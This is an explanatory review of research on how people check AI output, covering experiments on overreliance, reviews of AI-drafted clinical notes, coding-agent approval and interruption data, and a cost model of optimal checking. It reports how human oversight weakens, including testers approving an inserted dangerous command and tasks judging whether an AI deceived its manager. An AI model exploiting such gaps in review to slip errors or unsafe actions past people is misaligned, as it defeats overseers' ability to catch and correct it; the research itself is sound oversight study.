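If people skip checks to save effort, they should catch more mistakes when checking is easier. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) lists an early study of this question, by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), among research in which explanations or interface design reduced overreliance and encouraged critical engagement. An explanation can reduce overreliance if it exposes a mistake faster than redoing the problem would, but one that only makes an answer sound more convincing could increase it.

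In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt-collection cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. An AI assistant that cited the relevant passages cut review time by 24% to 34%, depending on the requirement. People who used it made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. They were faster because the assistant saved them the work of searching through documents, not because they reviewed carelessly.

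Evidence that is easy to check may help most when it comes without an answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave fact-checkers different forms of AI help on cases where the AI was unsure. Of the forms that included the AI's verdict, the most persuasive helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. The only form that helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong showed search results and selected evidence with no verdict.

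| Fact-checkers' accuracy | Baseline | Evidence without a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI's verdict was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| AI's verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

The improvement in the second row is too small to distinguish from chance. Satisficing can explain why easily available evidence helps, but it less easily explains why adding a verdict would hurt, since a verdict does not make the evidence harder to read. The verdict may give people a reason to stop reading or change how they interpret what they read.

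### Paying people to think for themselves

The model in *When Thinking Pays Off* gives an exact rule for when effort costs lead a person to accept an AI's answer. Let P_AI be the probability that the AI is right, P_H the probability that the person would be right alone, *λ* the cost of the person's effort, *γ* the reward for a correct answer and *β* the penalty for a wrong one. The person accepts if

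P_AI ≥ P_H − *λ* ÷ (*γ* + *β*)

If a person earns 6p for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and finds the effort of thinking equivalent to losing 0.6p, the last term is 0.1. Someone who would be right 79% of the time working alone will then accept an answer that is only 70% likely to be right. The gap shrinks when the stakes are higher or the work is easier. An employer can also close it by paying a bonus of *λ* ÷ P_H for each correct answer that a person works out alone.

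Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses for solving a task oneself instead of accepting the AI's answer. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned 6p per correct answer either way. A second earned 3p per correct answer, plus another 3p if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3p per correct answer, plus 6p for solving an image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

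| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus on doubtful images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The fall in acceptance is large and supports the idea that people decide how much to think partly by how much they are paid for it. However, some of the fall was only apparent, because people chose to solve the image and then gave the AI's answer anyway. This happened in 45% of responses with a bonus on every image, compared with 17% without a bonus. The bonus schemes also halved the pay for accepting a correct AI answer, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rewarding effort.

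The evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is much weaker than the paper's statistics suggest. With 60 people in each group, the overall gain of 0.09 standard deviations would normally give a *t*-statistic of about 0.5, well within the range of chance, but the paper reports 5.04. Its weighting of participants seems to have made the groups count as far larger than they were. The same problem affects the gain on images where people usually beat the AI. At 0.25 standard deviations, that gain would not normally be statistically significant either. The targeted group also worked more slowly, so its members gave about 15 correct answers each in the five minutes, against about 16 in the group with no bonus.

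### Raising the stakes when the AI is wrong

Paying people for accuracy is a clearer test of whether they were holding back effort than paying them for independent work, because it lets them choose where to put that effort.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that their AI almost always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The table shows the third experiment, in which a reminder of these stakes appeared with every question. The share of wrong answers is 100%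 minus the shares of correct answers and declined questions.

| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI available, no stakes | AI available, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 32% | 87% | 76% |

Stakes made people more careful with the AI. They asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they gave more correct answers. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Under the payment rule, answering made sense only if people thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. When there were stakes, people without AI lost an average of about half a cent per question, and people with AI lost about six cents.

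The results were similar in the fourth experiment, where the advice appeared whether or not people asked for it. With stakes, people declined to answer 39% of the time without AI and 7% of the time with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to decline to answer, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments, so stakes and AI seem to have acted separately.

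The response to stakes fits satisficing. The reliance on AI that remained when something was at stake was probably over-trust. In the second experiment, participants rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it when nothing was at stake, and at 74 and 38 when something was. Someone who believes the AI is probably right has no reason to decline, however much a mistake costs. Many participants may have formed that belief by using AI on ordinary questions, where it would have served them better. The experiment does not show how people treat an AI that is usually right, and the researchers did not record whether anyone checked the advice elsewhere. It also provides little evidence about vigilance failure, because six questions are too few for attention to fade and the AI's mistakes were common.

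In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether an AI's answers were right. Their three experiments had more than 1,300 participants, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Payment and feedback on each question changed how well people did overall, but a faulty AI still reduced their accuracy. People who trusted AI more, scored lower on reasoning ability or enjoyed effortful thinking less were more likely to follow the faulty AI. These differences suggest that people's beliefs about AI and the effort of thinking both matter.

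One earlier result is harder to explain as satisficing. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who stood to lose money took longer over their decisions but became less accurate and less able to tell good AI advice from bad. They tried harder when the stakes rose, as a satisficer would, but the extra time did not help. The vigilance account predicts that higher stakes will more readily increase the time people spend than the number of errors they catch. Anxiety about losing money could also have produced this result, as could a task in which more thought doesn't reveal the answer.

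### How assistance lets mistakes through

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether people are correcting a smaller share of mistakes. Xu and colleagues gave people 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, along with the AI's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. People's accuracy on the test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, which could have been due to chance. People had therefore improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions.

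*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found that assistance made people worse at this. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The tasks included checking facts, judging whether an AI's message was deceptive, and judging whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe instruction. Sampura Research led the project, with co-authors at Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute.

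Some people worked unaided. Others saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale but without the AI's confidence. A third group worked through subtasks that Gemini had prepared, many with answers already filled in. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer from three people. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, that answer was right 36.7% of the time when people worked unaided and 20.6% when they had Sonnet's help. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it was right 36.2% of the time unaided and 21.8% with the subtasks. The next table gives these results per 100 questions.

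| Per 100 questions (calculated) | Unaided, compared with Sonnet | Three candidate answers from Sonnet | Unaided, compared with Gemini | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, people right | 12.7 | 7.1 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
| AI wrong, people wrong | 22.0 | 27.6 | 23.4 | 28.6 |
| AI right, people wrong | 15.5 | 10.7 | 14.2 | 6.9 |
| Wrong human answers in total | 37.5 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 35.5 |

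With Sonnet's help, people repeated about five or six more of the AI's mistakes per 100 questions but made about five fewer of their own, so the total barely changed. With Gemini's subtasks, the drop in their own mistakes was larger, and they did slightly better overall. If the goal is for people to catch what the AI misses, though, both kinds of help made them less useful. On detailed plans that the robot should have refused, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidate answers and to 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks.

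The unaided 36.7% measures how often people answered correctly without seeing an AI answer, so it is not a catch rate in the usual sense. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. They judged mistakes by the answers each AI gave when working alone, which sometimes differed from the advice people saw. On some factual questions, the AI working alone could search the web, but the assistant could not. Still, the fall appeared with both kinds of assistance.

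Shi and colleagues found that people often took substantially longer with assistance, without a consistent gain in accuracy, so reduced effort does not explain the errors well. In one example, people compared two replies to a worried writer. Unaided, all three picked the reply the writer had preferred, in 27 to 80 seconds. With Gemini's subtasks, all three picked the other one, in 57 to 347 seconds. Most of the subtasks came with answers that favoured the wrong reply, so working through them gave people more reasons to make the AI's mistake.

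Vigilance failure doesn't fit either, at least in the form that depends on errors being rare. The AIs were wrong on more than a third of the questions, so nobody had learned to expect perfect answers. In another example, three unaided people correctly judged that a trading program had not deceived its manager. Three others, who saw arguments for both answers, all decided that it had, but were less confident than the unaided group. They had apparently noticed that something was doubtful and gone along with the AI's preferred answer anyway. On the deception questions, when Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the right one, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They could not see the ranking, so the rationale for the wrong answer was presumably more persuasive.

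Selective automation might avoid this by keeping people's judgement for cases where the AI is unsure. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of human help. Even with the best rule for each, people and AI together scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two alone. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points from a similar approach. So selective automation worked in the fact-checking experiment but does not work for every task. The AI has to be unsure in the cases that people can get right. On the unsafe robot tasks, one rule left 39 of Sonnet's mistakes uncorrected although people had answered correctly, because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times it was asked.

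## How people check AI text, code and agents at work, 2025 and 2026

Most of the experiments gave people short questions with known answers. At work, an AI may draft a ten-page report, a reply to a worried patient or a new software feature. Such output often has no single correct answer to check against, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). A reviewer has to work out what might be wrong with a draft before looking for it. Two careful reviewers may also disagree about whether a draft contains a mistake, which makes error rates and catch rates harder to measure.

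Reviewers can catch invented citations only by looking them up, and some invented citations get published. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that does not exist. The Australian government published a Deloitte report containing an invented quotation from a court judgment, and the error became public only after a university researcher alerted the media.

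Checking can also take longer than producing the draft. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, describes a comparison in which the AI drafted a note of a 15-minute appointment in about a minute. In a separate simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, produces an average of 2,400 words of output per user instruction. Reading all of that at 240 words a minute would take ten minutes.

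### Whether polish hides mistakes

A well-written draft may look more accurate than it is. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A draft can also be better written without being more accurate. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small simulated study by Kaur and colleagues, in which health professionals rated ten replies to patients by an older model, GPT-3.5, and ten by doctors. They rated the AI's replies as more readable and more empathetic, but not significantly different in accuracy.

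Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its Claude models from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude made something to use outside the conversation, such as a document, app or piece of code. Users gave more direction in those conversations than in the others. For example, they were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points). But they were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 points), question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1 points) or point out missing context (by 5.2 points).

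The output's polish could explain this, but so could the kind of work. A web page design needs less fact-checking than a legal analysis. Users may also test an app by running it or show a document to a colleague, and neither check would appear in the conversation. Anthropic mentions all these possibilities but cannot tell which apply.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, says it is plausible that fluent language makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but it found no study that tested this directly. People also accept wrong advice that comes without persuasive prose. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a suggested category for each, which they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced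 radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% correctly when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Researchers would have to put the same mistakes into polished and clumsy versions of a draft to isolate the effect of fluency.

### Three changes that look alike

Reviewers who spend less time on each draft may not have become less careful. Suppose a reviewer who receives ten drafts a day goes from spending six minutes on each to spending three. If ten drafts still arrive each day, the reviewer has cut checking from an hour a day to half an hour. If twenty now arrive, the reviewer still checks for an hour a day, and the extra volume explains the shorter time per draft. Hiring another reviewer would help with the extra volume, but it might not lead anyone to check more carefully when the number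 of drafts hasn't changed.

The reviewer may also have changed method. Someone supervising an AI agent can approve each action before it happens, or let the agent run and intervene when something looks wrong. A person who lets the agent run will approve far fewer actions but may be watching just as closely. However, they can catch only mistakes that produce some visible sign.

### What workers report

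*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three real tasks, which gave 936 usable examples. They said they had thought critically in 59% of those examples.

For each task, workers rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do it on a scale from 1 to 5. The odds that they reported thinking critically were half as high for each extra point of confidence (a coefficient of −0.69 in a logistic regression). For example, a worker with a 60% chance of reporting it at one level of confidence would have a 43% chance at the next level up. Workers reported more critical thinking when they were confident that they could do the task themselves or evaluate the AI's output.

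Workers' general trust in AI made no detectable difference to how much they thought about a task once Lee and colleagues accounted for their confidence in the AI on that task. People seem to have thought less about tasks they believed the AI could handle, as satisficing predicts. But over-trust would produce the same pattern, and the survey didn't measure how good the AI's work was. The effect could also run in reverse, with less checking keeping people confident.

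"Critical thinking" here includes setting goals and rewording prompts as well as checking the result. When Lee and colleagues asked how much effort it took to evaluate and quality-check the work, people reported less effort than without AI in 55% of examples, about the same in 29% and more in 16%. Less effort could mean that people checked less, or that the AI made the same amount of checking easier.

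The workers' written explanations are more informative about why they did not check. The table shows how many of the 319 gave each reason.

| Reason for not thinking critically | Workers |
|---|---|
| Trusted or relied on the AI | 83 |
| Could not properly inspect the output | 58 |
| Task seemed trivial | 55 |
| Lacked time | 44 |
| Not part of their job | 11 |

People who don't check AI output on trivial tasks are saving effort in the way Simon described. A sales representative who risked dismissal for missing a daily quota had little time to think about the output, whatever its quality. A marketing writer left checking to another part of the team, which is reasonable if that part of the team does it.

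Neither account of reduced checking fits the 58 people who could not inspect the output. Someone who doesn't know a language gains little from rereading a translation into it, however attentive they are or high the stakes. This may also be why people who felt able to evaluate the AI's work reported more critical thinking.

### Lapses people remember and mistakes they miss

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it closely. They said they checked more when the stakes were high, and less when they were in a hurry or confident in the AI. One had checked an AI's work at first, but stopped after seeing it do a good job. Interviews cannot show how common each of these habits is.

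Some interviewees knew they were not checking carefully. One called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Another said that when very busy they might not notice they had stopped thinking about the output. Several recognised a lapse only when something went wrong. For example, one started verifying again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Interviews will tend to miss the lapses that matter most, because people cannot report mistakes they never discovered.

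Dissanayake and colleagues then watched 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automated check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the check. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

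In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the provided example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. The table shows how far people got on the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome.

| Stage | Tasks reaching it |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automated check | 65 |
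| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed another two defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. The largest drop was between the tasks where people checked something and those where they checked something relevant to the defect. A record of review effort would have shown that most of the people who failed had checked the code. They would have said so too, since they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place.

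Lack of skill explains part of this. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People also spent longer on tasks where they resolved the defect (10.8 minutes) than on those where they didn't (5.8 minutes). But the longer time includes fixing the code, so the gap overstates how much patience helps.

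Developers also use shortcuts to decide when to stop checking. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits save a lot of time when the tests are thorough, but they can miss silent defects, which by definition pass the tests.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had turned out. They did some extra checking on about 92% of tasks both before and after this feedback, but they got better at it, resolving 28% of silent defects before and 51% after. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

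Interviewees said that people start checking again after they discover an error, but the evidence for this was weaker. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If that difference is real, one correct task was enough to undo the effect of the failure. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others. The agent's code was also wrong in four of the six tasks, so the study could not test how people check an agent that rarely fails.

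### Doctors and their AI-drafted messages and notes

Hospital software logs how long doctors spend on real messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of them simulations. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. Many felt the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

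*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* breaks the time down. The table gives medians, so the first two rows do not add up to the third.

| Seconds per message | Started from a blank reply | Kept at least 10% of the AI's draft | Kept less than 10% of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before acting | 34 | 53 | 54 |
| Writing | 88 | 74 | 100 |
| Total | 157 | 153 | 171 |

Clinicians who used a draft spent more time reading and less time writing, and their total time was about the same as for a blank reply. Measuring only writing time would make it look as if they had put in less effort, when much of the work had moved to reading. The clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages answered with and without one may also have differed in difficulty.

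These times don't show whether the extra 19 seconds of reading was enough, because hospital logs could show similar reading times for doctors who caught very different numbers of mistakes. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors missed most of the faulty drafts.

The amount of editing is just as ambiguous. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, an AI listened to appointments and drafted the notes. Among the 960 notes with editing data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched. A doctor might leave a note untouched after reading it carefully and finding it correct, or without reading it at all.

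Individual doctors changed between 2% and 69% of the words in the drafts on average. Personal habit probably explains some of that range, and the quality of the drafts may explain some too. The median was 8% in family practice and 34% among ear, nose and throat specialists, whose appointments the AI may have handled less well.

Review can remove most errors when there are many to find. *For the record* reports that human review of speech recognition notes reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those reviewers had good reason to expect mistakes, and a misheard word, unlike an omission, is often visible in the text.

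### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Records of how people supervise coding agents are much larger and cover behaviour that people may not remember or admit to. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agent they describe.

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action before it went ahead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next.)

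Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users move from approving every step to stepping in when something needs their attention. The figures fit that explanation and count against the idea that experienced users simply stop supervising. But some of the increase in interruptions comes from turning approvals off, because users who do so are no longer asked before each action and can only stop a bad one by interrupting.

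Users interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. They supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

Comparing new and experienced users does not show how any one person changed. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start, and those who distrusted it may have stopped using it.

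In Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out a particular action.

A 97% approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of actions if 97% were acceptable. Users may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds. Finding out whether users read the requests requires knowing which ones they should have refused.

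Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in coding sessions in which one ordinary request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published this result to justify replacing users' approvals with its own automated check. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they were not working on their own code.

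The fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% resembles the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands also has good reason to expect another, and may have decided to stop reading. The refusal rate alone cannot distinguish that decision from a lapse of attention. The rate was low even early on, so fatigue cannot explain most of the failures.

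Anthropic found that 62% of users had already chosen at least once to bypass permission requests altogether or to stop the agent from asking about a type of command. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have used the automated check unless the user chooses otherwise. Records from after that date will be weaker evidence of what users prefer, because many people leave default settings alone.

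### More output for the same reviewers

Li and colleagues report that Google has said AI now generates 75% of its new code and engineers approve it. If AI has increased the total amount of code, those engineers may be spending less time reviewing each line without being any less diligent.

Experts may have more AI output to check than beginners do. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, a model rated each user's expertise at the task. An instruction from a typical novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts can probably judge the output faster, but they would have to read more than five times as much to check everything.

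Long tasks also make it impractical to approve every step. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. This could be because people who attempt complex tasks trust agents more, but it could equally be because those tasks have too many steps to approve one by one.

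High volume can shorten review time even when no AI has written the material. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes a Los Angeles court whose staff receive up to 30,000 debt-collection requests a year. The study estimates that the court's attorneys have an average of four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements. That short time reflects the caseload and isn't evidence that the attorneys trust the filings. Trained research assistants took 14 minutes to apply the study's guidelines to a case. In an audit of 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the debt collector, 4% had defects serious enough that it should not have done so.

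### The same reviewers with a better AI

Most of the workplace evidence is correlational, which is its main weakness. It compares different people or different tasks, and few studies follow the same reviewers as their AI improves. Lee and colleagues surveyed each worker once. The hospital logs compare messages with and without an AI draft, not drafts from a poor AI and a good one.

Even records that cover several months are hard to interpret, because people give a better AI different work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. If users checked less over that period, the cause might have been the better AI or the change in tasks. If they checked as much as before, they might still have come to trust the AI more, because harder tasks might otherwise have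 led them to check more.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff come closest to comparing how much AI improved with how much less people checked it. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of times a person intervened in a session fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3.

Staff may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes. Anthropic does not report how many it made, so the 39% fall in interventions could mean that staff became better or worse at catching them. Assuming each intervention corrected one mistake, staff corrected a larger share of mistakes in December than in August if mistakes per session fell by half, but a smaller share if they fell by only a quarter.

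## How much checking is worth doing as error rates fall: a model of 2026

Anthropic's staff may have caught a smaller share of their agent's mistakes in December 2025 than in August, but they may still have been checking the right amount. In *Counting the Bandages*, Solomon Lijo, an independent researcher, calculates how much checking is worth doing, using a theory the US Navy developed for finding submarines.

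### From submarines to drafts

*Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) traces the field to Bernard Koopman and colleagues in the navy's antisubmarine research group during the Second World War. Suppose a lookout has a small chance *g* of spotting the target at each glance, and the glances are independent. The chance of missing it in all *n* glances is (1 − *g*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*ng*). Each extra glance therefore adds less to the chance of spotting the target than the one before.

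Philip Morse, who directed the group, found the same pattern in everyday searches. His *Search Theory* (1974) applies the formula to someone looking for a book on unsorted shelves, and reports that people get through 100 to 200 books a minute. At 150 a minute, a person searching 1,500 books has a 63% chance of finding the right one in ten minutes and an 86% chance in twenty.

Koopman (1957) published a rule, first given in a confidential navy report, for dividing search effort between places. The searcher should start where a minute of looking is most likely to succeed, and move on once failure there has made the next place equally promising. Some places may never be worth searching. In one of Morse's examples, the target has a 40% chance of being in one fifth of the area. A searcher with little time should spend all of it there, even though the target is more likely to be elsewhere.

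Lijo treats a whole draft as one such place. If it contains a mistake, a reviewer who checks for *V* minutes finds it with probability

1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find a mistake that is there. A mistake that the reviewer finds takes *R* minutes to repair. One that the reviewer misses costs somebody *c* minutes later. The AI's error rate is *q*, and no draft has more than one mistake that matters. The reviewer knows *q*, decides in advance how long to check, and tries to keep the total number of minutes as low as possible, including those that missed mistakes cost other people.

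After *V* minutes, the chance that the draft contains a mistake the reviewer has not found is *q*·e^(−*V*/κ). Another minute of checking has about one chance in κ of finding such a mistake, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. The extra minute is therefore worth spending only while the chance of an unfound mistake is above

*q*† = κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

If the error rate is already below *q*†, checking is not worth starting. If it is higher, the best checking time is

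*V** = κ · ln(*q* ÷ *q*†)

and the reviewer stops when the chance of an unfound mistake has fallen to *q*†. The escaped-error rate is then *q*† however good or bad the AI is, and the catch rate is 1 − *q*†/*q*.

### The same finished work from a much lower catch rate

In Lijo's example, a mistake takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and a missed one wastes ten hours, so *q*† is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. The table's last two columns show the total expected minutes spent on checking, repairs and missed mistakes.

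| Error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escaped-error rate | Total minutes per draft | Total if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 | 60 |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% | 9.5 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 | 6 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 3 | 3 |

Between the first row and the third, the reviewer goes from catching nearly every mistake to catching about one in seven, yet the client receives the same number of mistakes. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't prove failure. Better AI saves time but doesn't improve the finished work until the error rate drops below *q*†.

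A reviewer who kept spending 12.3 minutes on each draft after the error rate fell to 1% would let only 0.08% of drafts through with a mistake. But the extra 11.5 minutes per draft would save only about 4.5 minutes of later trouble.

Checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold drop in errors saves the same 11.5 minutes as long as checking remains worthwhile. The error rate at which checking stops being worthwhile depends on the stakes. If a missed mistake wasted 100 hours instead of ten, *q*† would be about 0.08%, and a draft from an AI with a 1% error rate would be worth checking for just over 12 minutes.

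Making mistakes quicker to find also improves the finished work. If κ fell from five minutes to two and a half, the escaped-error rate would halve. The best checking time would fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 at an error rate of 10%, but at 1% it would rise from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because checks that were hardly worth making would become worthwhile. If reviewers got better tools and then spent longer on a very good AI's drafts, their manager might wrongly conclude that the tools had failed.

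The model can also show when people probably check too little. In a study by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors let mistakes through in about 15% of their messages. If a mistake took five minutes on average to find, that much checking would be right only if missing one were as bad as losing about 34 minutes more than it takes to repair. If it took one minute to find, the figure would be about seven minutes. Both figures look too low for false or harmful medical advice, so the doctors probably checked too little, unless more checking would not have revealed the mistakes.

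### What over-trust costs

Suppose a reviewer believes that the error rate is *m* times lower than it is, but still thinks some checking is worthwhile. Lijo shows that *m* times as many mistakes escape and that the total cost per draft rises by

κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes

For example, a reviewer who thinks the error rate is 1% when it is actually 10% checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and misses mistakes in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. Recorded working time falls by about 12 minutes per draft, but the total loss, with missed mistakes also counted in minutes, rises by 33.5 minutes.

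The same formula applies to under-trust, where *m* is less than one. The table shows the extra cost per draft when the true error rate is 10%.

| Size of misjudgement | Error rate believed too low | Error rate believed too high |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.5 min | 1.0 min |
| Fivefold | 12.0 min | 4.0 min |
| Tenfold | 33.5 min | 7.0 min |

Trusting an AI too much does more harm than trusting it too little by the same amount, because missed mistakes are very harmful and extra checking has diminishing returns. Lijo therefore advises people who can't judge exactly how reliable an AI is to err on the side of distrust.

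That advice becomes weaker as the AI improves, because over-trust can do no more harm than not checking at all. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who doesn't check loses only 2.5 minutes per draft compared with checking for the best length of time, while one who believes the rate is 20% wastes seven minutes. In this example, underestimating the error rate tenfold is worse than overestimating it tenfold only if the true rate is above about 3%. Below 0.85%, over-trust wastes no time, because the reviewer is right not to check.

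People who trust AI too much may work faster and make more mistakes, but so may people who decide that careful checking isn't worth the time. In the experiment with management consultants, on the task that the AI got wrong, those who had AI and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without AI, and gave wrong answers 24.5 percentage points more often. Lijo calculates that this trade was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. The consultants may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have known its true error rate and checked little because they expected a wrong answer in an experiment to do little harm. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

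### How many clean audits it takes to stop checking

An employer who wants to stop reviewing an AI's drafts needs evidence that its error rate is below *q*†. They can get it by checking a sample of drafts completely. If the error rate is *q*, the chance that *k* drafts in a row are all correct is (1 − *q*)^*k*. At *q* = 0.85%, that chance drops below 5% once *k* reaches 352, so an employer who finds no mistakes in 352 drafts can be 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold. In general, the employer needs to audit about 3 ÷ *q*† drafts, so higher stakes require more audits. If a missed mistake loses the employer 100 hours, they need to audit about 3,600 drafts.

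Many AIs that are good enough would fail this test. One with an error rate of 0.4%, less than half the threshold, has only a 24% chance of producing 352 correct drafts in a row.

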